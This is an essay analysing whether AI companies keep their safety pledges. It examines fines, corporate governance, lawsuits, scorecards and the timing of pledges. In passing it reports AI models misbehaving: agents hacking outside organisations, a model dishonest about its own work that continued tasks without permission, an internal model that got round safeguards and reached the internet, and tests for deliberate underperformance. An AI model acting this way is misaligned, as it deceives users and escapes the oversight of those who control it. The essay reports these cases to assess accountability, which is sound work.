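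SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size. At the annual revenue rate of $65 billion it reached in August, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. A company that cared only about money would comply mainly because a finding against it would be embarrassing, so in practice the law relies heavily on reputation.

A European fine could be almost 2,000 times as large. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.95 billion. Avoiding it would justify the $500 million delay in the earlier example if the company otherwise had more than about a 26% chance of paying the full fine. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose models.

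The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter write a framework, send it to the Commission and report on how they apply it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

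Officials have only begun to test these powers. The Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Who can stop Anthropic

A company can also bind itself by giving power to people who don't profit from breaking its promises. Anthropic has done this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove most of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

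The trust's everyday powers over models are narrower than its power over the board. Sharma explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They need approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. Otherwise, trustees who objected to a release would have to work through the directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the model might already be on sale.

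The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei, who could break a tie as chief executive. Until the trustees filled the seat, they did not have the majority that the structure was meant to give them.

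Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the eligible voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. At the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake could cost as much as $150 billion, or somewhat less because some shares carry no votes. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but members of the public cannot.

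Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors accept lower profits. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of such companies must balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests, while directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", as Gadinis (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test*. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed company can sue over how directors strike this balance if they hold a stake of about $2 million, but the people a dangerous model might hurt can't. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The status therefore does much more to protect a board that chooses safety than to make a board choose it.

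The ruling also makes directors' stated reasons less reliable. Google's parent company and Meta are traditional corporations. A director of a traditional Delaware corporation who wanted to delay a model out of sincere concern would be wise to tell the board that an accident would damage the company's reputation, because shareholders can't object to that reason.

### Who can stop OpenAI

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they allowed this arrangement in October 2025. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.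 This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two.

On paper, OpenAI's foundation seems to matter more than Anthropic's public benefit status, because OpenAI has the same status as well as a committee with direct power over releases and two attorneys general who can hold it to its terms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) nevertheless calls Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than the foundation. The weakness in OpenAI's arrangement is that the committee answers to the foundation's board, and when the arrangement began, nearly all of that board's members were also directors of the company the committee might need to stop.

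Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Nobody had legally overruled them, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, especially now that many employees hold shares worth millions.

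### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which includes the former xAI. They asked the court in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best on that date, and to ban AI systems from researching more capable AI by themselves (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The nonprofits did not ask the court to enforce any pledge.

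The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and point to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

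The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating California's law against unfair business practices. Private parties can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the order the plaintiffs want will be much harder to justify. The companies don't fully understand their models, but people also use drugs and aircraft whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty, because other controls keep the risk acceptable. Amodei's quoted 25% was about the future of AI as a whole, so it is not an admission about any particular Anthropic product.

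Even if the suit fails, it gives leaders a reason to talk less about danger, because the plaintiffs would have had less to quote if a company's executives had always called the risk imaginary. Warnings that leaders make from now on are slightly better evidence of sincerity than earlier ones, since leaders now know that a lawyer may read their words out in court.

### How liability can weaken promises

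Legal liability can make a pledge a credible signal of intent, because a company that plans to break its word expects to pay more in fines than one that plans to keep it. But liability can also deter sincere companies, which sometimes break promises by mistake. Suppose that the fine for breaking a precise promise is $1 billion, that a sincere company has a 5% chance of breaking it by accident, and that an insincere one has a 60% chance of having to pay. The average cost of making the promise is then $50 million for the sincere company and $600 million for the insincere one. If being believed is worth $100 million, only the sincere company will make the promise. If being believed is worth $40 million, neither will, and both will publish something vague instead.

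The law could therefore leave the public with fewer precise promises, although people could trust the remaining ones more. Lawyers already have good reasons to replace "we will" with "we aim to". SB 53 gives companies a similar incentive, because a framework that promises little is the easiest to comply with. The European rules avoid part of this problem by imposing duties that apply whether or not a company has promised anything.

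Joint promises carry their own legal risk. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, Bot Mutiny reports. Some of these companies are also defending themselves against a claim that they failed to stop. If the claim of an illegal agreement succeeds, it will discourage joint pledges, which a sincere company might need most because it can slow down with less fear of falling behind if its rivals do too.

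### Decisions that rules leave open

The reply to the enforcement view is that motive still matters wherever the rules leave companies discretion, and AI rules leave a lot. Companies largely design their own tests and decide whether a strange result is worth investigating. Two companies could comply equally well with SB 53 while one looked hard for dangerous behaviour and the other chose tests it expected to pass.

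Officials also depend on companies to tell them what went wrong. Gadinis thinks monitoring is Anthropic's weakest point, and cites scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. If a company hides its failures, it is less likely to be punished, and even a $2 billion fine may not deter it. Companies also lobby over the rules, as Anthropic did with its draft federal bill, so their motives affect how much enforcement there is.

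Penalties after an accident are least effective against the harms that AI companies' most serious pledges address. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and no court could fine anyone after a catastrophe that destroys society. For those harms, the public has to rely on officials who can intervene beforehand and on people inside the companies who notice the danger in time.

SB 53 protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The protection is useful only if a company has employees who would want to report one. A company that hired people who sincerely care about safety, merely to improve its image, may therefore have made itself easier to police.

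## Whether companies do what they pledged

AI companies have had up to three years to keep their safety pledges. A company that feared the harm AI could do would work equally hard on all of its pledges, whereas one that cared only about its reputation would keep those outsiders can check and save money on the rest. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have compared companies' pledges with their conduct several times. They have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish, so they know far less about whether companies keep the pledges that outsiders can't easily check.

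### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. They split the promise to protect unreleased model weights into three questions: whether the company described its defences against hackers, had a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and limited access to staff who needed it. They answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, judging each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024. They gave a point only where public documents supported a yes.

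Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%), about halfway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The full team settled the rest. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, nobody had specified how much a company must do to "protect children".

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which was the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score was 52% in the published version and 53% in a preprint.

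| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |

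The last figure is from the published version. A table in the preprint has 23%, apparently because it gives Palantir full marks, which no company earned according to the preprint's text. The top figure overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

### Broken promises and undisclosed ones

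These scores seem to support the reputational explanation. Companies scored best on labeling AI-generated images, which is easy to see and fairly cheap, and worst on security, which is hidden and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review backed by many governments, evidently draws on this study when it says that companies showed "the lowest commitment to model weight security efforts".

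The study by Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed about their security. A company could score zero by guarding its weights well and saying nothing about it, or get full marks by publishing a good policy and ignoring it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a security system would weaken it. Eleven companies scored zero, and it is hard to believe that all of them left their weights unguarded, since even a purely selfish company would protect such valuable property. Low scores on weight security are therefore poor evidence about motive.

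Outsiders can learn more from the promise to publish reports, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published the results of safety evaluations. A company trying to attract customers would behave this way, since a list of capabilities also advertises its models. But some of the other eleven may not have had to publish a report, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones.

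It is harder to explain why eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward scheme is cheap and looks good. Perhaps they didn't want to pay strangers to find embarrassing faults. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that even the companies with schemes often kept them narrow. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told Transformer the promise was so vague that such a scheme arguably still complied.

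He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could count as a step towards self-replication.

The companies with the most public attention scored highest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. That fits a reputational motive, since OpenAI has more to lose from a scandal about AI than Adobe does. But the six also employ more safety researchers, and their models are more dangerous, so sincere concern about safety would produce the same ranking.

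### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, and anyone can check whether they did. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and from smaller companies such as Cohere and Naver.

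A framework takes little work to write, so a company worried about its reputation should have met the deadline. The eight that missed it may have expected few people to notice, because most of them get less attention from the press and safety researchers than OpenAI or Google.

The frameworks that companies did publish are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company is following them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave them low scores, which it said might be natural in such a young field, and found commitments so loose that it was difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

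xAI's framework included a precise limit, and xAI promptly exceeded it. The company had published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. The final version came out in August. It said that xAI would accept the risk of releasing a model if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK.

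In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question without the role. If the two answers differ, the first counts as a lie.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, by the journalist Rocket Drew, reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, which now makes such breaches illegal. In its report, xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These reasons may be sensible, but the framework made no exception for them, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch post, points out.

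The post also argues that the limit was nearly worthless, because a model that lies when told to play a role would not necessarily pursue its own goals against its makers. The breach may therefore have added little risk. Outsiders could prove the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the result. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without breaking its pledge.

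### Missing and late safety reports

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, free for anyone to use, but it had not published any safety results. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul. Google explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Users could expect faults from a model with that label, but the label did not limit who could use the model or what for.

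Google published a short report three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. On 28 April, almost five weeks after the release, Google published a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It concluded from them that the model had improved significantly at hacking, among other things, but was not yet dangerous.

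In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google denied this and told TIME that it had shared the model with the British government's AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. It had not named any testers in its April document.

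Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much fuller, covering independent outside testing and whether the model might notice it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Criticism may have contributed to the change, but so may the model's greater capabilities and the new laws in California and Europe.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advised xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but had not given the results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI did not answer her questions. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

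The company published its first report the following month and has kept publishing them since. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) both give results of safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

The xAI case weakens the argument that a founder's early warnings about AI show that the company's safety pledges are sincere. Musk has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so his warnings are as old as those of Altman or Amodei. They may well be sincere, but xAI still did not publish its safety report on time.

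OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). As with Google's label "experimental", the company itself decides whether its product fits the category.

Chinese developers publish much less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests that they didn't publish. Most of the nine companies never signed the Seoul commitments, and the count includes models released before those commitments existed. The review is therefore mainly evidence of how rarely companies publish safety results when they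 haven't promised to and few people in their home country demand it.

### OpenAI's reading of its own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

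OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report on the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

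OpenAI may have always meant the rule this way. But the company explained the rule only when it released a model that would otherwise have seemed to break it, and the people interpreting the rule wanted to release the model. Even when a company acts in bad faith, a watchdog can't easily show it in that situation.

A second dispute concerns a promise that was easy to check. In the document that SB 53 requires, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the company's three major releases since May (the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) had any tiers.

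OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control. The omission is awkward for OpenAI because it had just disclosed an escape by its own models, and its chief executive called for a treaty to slow AI development on the day Forlini's article appeared.

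Neither motive explains this omission well. A company worried about its image would have filled in the four numbers, which would have taken almost no effort, and a company worried about losing control of its models would have cared most about that category. OpenAI's page introducing the document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes it as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". The omission may have happened because the people who write documents for regulators are not the people who test models, and nobody was responsible for keeping the promise.

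### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades the leading companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

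| Company | Previous grade (winter 2025) | July 2026 grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
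| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh even though it had begun to publish safety reports. The reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to its release decisions. Some changes in grade reflect small differences in score. OpenAI lost its C+ because it scored 2.28, just below the required 2.3.

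The top companies scored much higher on sharing information than on "existential safety". Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information and OpenAI and Google each earned a B−, while no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The reputational explanation predicts this pattern, because publishing a document is easier than being ready to control a superhuman machine. But nobody knows how to control one yet, so even a sincere company might get a poor grade.

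The Future of Life Institute found in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. It also concluded that the reassuring public statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ so much from their business conduct and lobbying that the companies' commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

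The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, a statement on the 2025 index, that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding standards were the only solution. An organisation that wants laws has an interest in finding that voluntary promises fail. Several of the reviewers also campaign on AI risk. Readers can check whether a company has rewritten a pause pledge, but they can't check the grades in the same way, because the institute keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

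The grades are also an imperfect measure of whether companies keep their promises. The reviewers judged companies by what they thought responsible conduct required, so DeepSeek could fail without having broken a promise. Mistral and Z.ai did make a promise in Seoul, and sixteen months after the deadline the index still recommended that both publish a full safety framework. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself, which release their models' weights so that customers can add their own controls. Four companies did not answer the survey (Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek), and three of them failed.

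The institute says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure", which works only if companies care what people think of them. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. More than half of the companies answered it this time, after showing hardly any interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. They might care about safety or about the grade, and the index could improve their conduct either way.

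### Models held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI and Google each held back a new model, a greater sacrifice than publishing a report. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Two days later, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

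Google's restriction may also have served as advertising. OpenAI's announcement is harder to explain as advertising, since few customers want a model that misleads them about its work. A company that cared only about money might still have cancelled the model, because users would soon have noticed the lies, and OpenAI had already had a summer of bad publicity over agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

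However, OpenAI's own researchers found the problems during internal testing. The company could have released the model on schedule, and for a while nobody outside would have known about them. This is about as close as the public record comes to a company keeping a promise when outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. OpenAI then explained its decision not to release on schedule to the Wall Street Journal, so it also received public credit.

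## When pledges are made and when they are weakened

OpenAI's own researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer did. Companies have made many other pledges only after an outsider found a fault, someone went to court or an employee resigned in protest. If a company makes promises when it is in trouble and weakens them once public attention fades, it appears to be managing its reputation. Anyone can check when pledges were made and weakened, but it is easy to read too much into the timing.

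### Pledges and the events before them

| Date | Pledge | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI: to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to building human-level AI, and help it instead | No scandal or threat |
| June 2018 | Google: not to build AI for weapons | Thousands of staff protested against a Pentagon contract |
| July 2023 | OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for controlling superintelligence | No scandal, though governments were discussing AI rules |
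| September 2023 | Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Policy | No scandal, but a British government summit was six weeks away |
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI: a board committee on safety | 17 May: the departing head of its alignment team criticised the company in public |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta: chatbots to avoid romantic talk and self-harm with teenagers | 14 August: a news investigation into its chatbot rules |
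| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls within a month | 26 August: a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI: no open-ended chats for under-18s | A year of lawsuits; on 28 October, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: a pause in training its most capable models | An internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet |
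| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: a training delay and a waiting period | 18 and 19 November: a critical public statement and a street protest |

The child-safety pledges of 2025 fit the reputational explanation best. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved those rules, and the company deleted the passage only after Reuters asked about it. It made its public pledge two weeks later. Meta already knew its own rules, so all it learned in August was that they were about to become public.

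OpenAI's motive is less clear. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company on 26 August. OpenAI promised parental controls a week later and released them before the end of September. It may have first heard of the death from the lawsuit, in which case a company that cared only about the boy, rather than its reputation, would have acted at about the same time. But OpenAI admitted on the day of the suit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it had evidently known that for a while.

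Character.AI, which ran chatbots that people used as companions, announced new protections in October 2024, on the day a Florida mother sued it over her 14-year-old son's suicide. It didn't bar minors from open-ended chats until a year later, one day after two senators introduced a bill that would have forced it to. By then, according to the company, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban put fairly little of its business at risk. But the ban went further than anything OpenAI or Meta had done, and it probably protected some teenagers, whatever the company's reasons were.

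### Why accidents make motives hard to read

An AI accident gives a company new evidence of danger at the moment when it has the most to lose from appearing careless. Concern about safety and concern for reputation both predict a pledge within weeks, so the timing of such a pledge doesn't show which motive prompted it.

Coincidence also produces some of the pattern. Suppose that a large AI company faces ten scandals, lawsuits, public resignations or threatening bills a year, scattered at random, and makes its pledges on random days. The chance that a given pledge comes within 30 days after at least one of these events is

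1 − e^(−10 × 30/365) ≈ 56%.

More than half of its pledges would then look like reactions, even though none was. The figure of ten events a year is invented, but it's probably too low for OpenAI in 2025 or 2026.

The date of a pledge is more useful for identifying its motive when the company and the public learned of a danger at different times. Concern about the danger better explains a pledge that follows the company's own discovery, while reputation better explains one that comes only after publicity, as Meta's chatbot rules did.

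Concern for reputation mostly explains why OpenAI set up its safety committee. On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of the Superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so they already knew about his complaint, and only the public's reaction to it was new that week. Eleven days later the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Sam Altman as a member, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations.

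That looks like damage control, but a resignation can also give more influence to people inside the company who have been making the same argument without success. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and it can now halt an OpenAI release. Even if the company made the pledge for a poor motive, people with better motives could use the committee.

The calls to slow AI down in 2026 came first from employees. In July, 1,386 people at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google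 DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that this had convinced him over the previous few months. His staff could see the same acceleration, so it could explain both documents. He also needed to retain employees and sell shares in the company. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, so from then on prospective investors were part of the audience for all its promises.

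The pledges that followed no scandal are better evidence of concern, but companies made them early, when keeping them required little sacrifice. OpenAI had no product to stop selling in 2018. In September 2023, Anthropic was years away from the capability levels that required the strictest precautions under its policy. Such pledges become informative when keeping them starts to require real sacrifice, and several companies have rewritten theirs at about that point.

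### Google's promise about weapons

Google made its promise about weapons when its staff objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The promise stayed on its website for almost seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

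By February 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, the employees who had pushed for the pledge had lost most of their power. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which it had not dared to do during the protests over Project Maven. If Google made the pledge to retain its engineers, it had less reason to honor it once they could no longer threaten to leave in large numbers. The executives may also have changed their minds. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many people with no stake in Google became more willing to see AI companies work for the military.

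### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's promise of July 2023 is the closest thing to an experiment on what a company does when outsiders can't check whether it keeps a pledge. Publishing the promise helped OpenAI advertise jobs on the new team, but nobody outside the company could see how it divided its chips.

The wording left room for argument because the promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. For example, if OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, the promise would cover the work of 2,000 chips for four years. If the company's total then grew tenfold, those 2,000 would be 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't promise to spread the computing power evenly over the four years, so it could have given the team almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth without breaking the promise.

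Fortune's sources said in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, ten months into the four years. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had lost his influence after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which left the researchers with no one at the top of the company to argue for their share.

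Two months after the disbanding, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team. Altman repeated this in public.

Kwon had a point about the team, since the original announcement said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and "safety" covers far more than that. For example, filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice count as safety work, and OpenAI would have needed them to sell the product anyway.

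Chips were extremely scarce in 2023 and 2024, and every team at OpenAI wanted more. That makes the refusals understandable, but it doesn't make them better evidence of concern for safety, because the share was reserved in advance to protect the research from that competition. Leike and Sutskever evidently meant what they had written. The people who controlled the chips either had never felt bound by the pledge or stopped feeling bound when the chips became valuable for other work.

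### A clause about rivals

In a new version of its safety framework, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

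A reasonable argument supports the clause. If anyone can already use a model that helps people make biological weapons, strict safeguards on a second model will stop few criminals, because they can use the first. OpenAI would lose customers with very little benefit to the public.

This reasoning causes problems when several companies follow it. Suppose safeguards range from 0 to 10, OpenAI and another careful company are both at 8, and a reckless developer releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI moves down to 4, which is still above the reckless developer. The other careful company now has two competitors well below it and moves to 5. Both careful companies have kept to their rules, yet criminals now have three poorly guarded models to choose from. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition is met.

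The revision also dropped persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks, leaving it to the company's rules for users. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new text no longer promised safety tests of "fine-tuned" models (versions trained further for a particular use) and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. The Financial Times had reported four days earlier that OpenAI now gave some testers days for work that had once taken months.

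Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety, had a clause about rivals before OpenAI added the one that critics treated as a sign of OpenAI's decline. Since October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The 2023 version of the policy also had an exception for extreme emergencies. OpenAI may have had other reasons for adding its clause, but Anthropic had already recognized the problem of competitors with weaker safeguards.

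### Anthropic drops its commitments to pause

When Anthropic introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic called this an incentive to solve the safety problem, because doing so would let the company move on to the next model.

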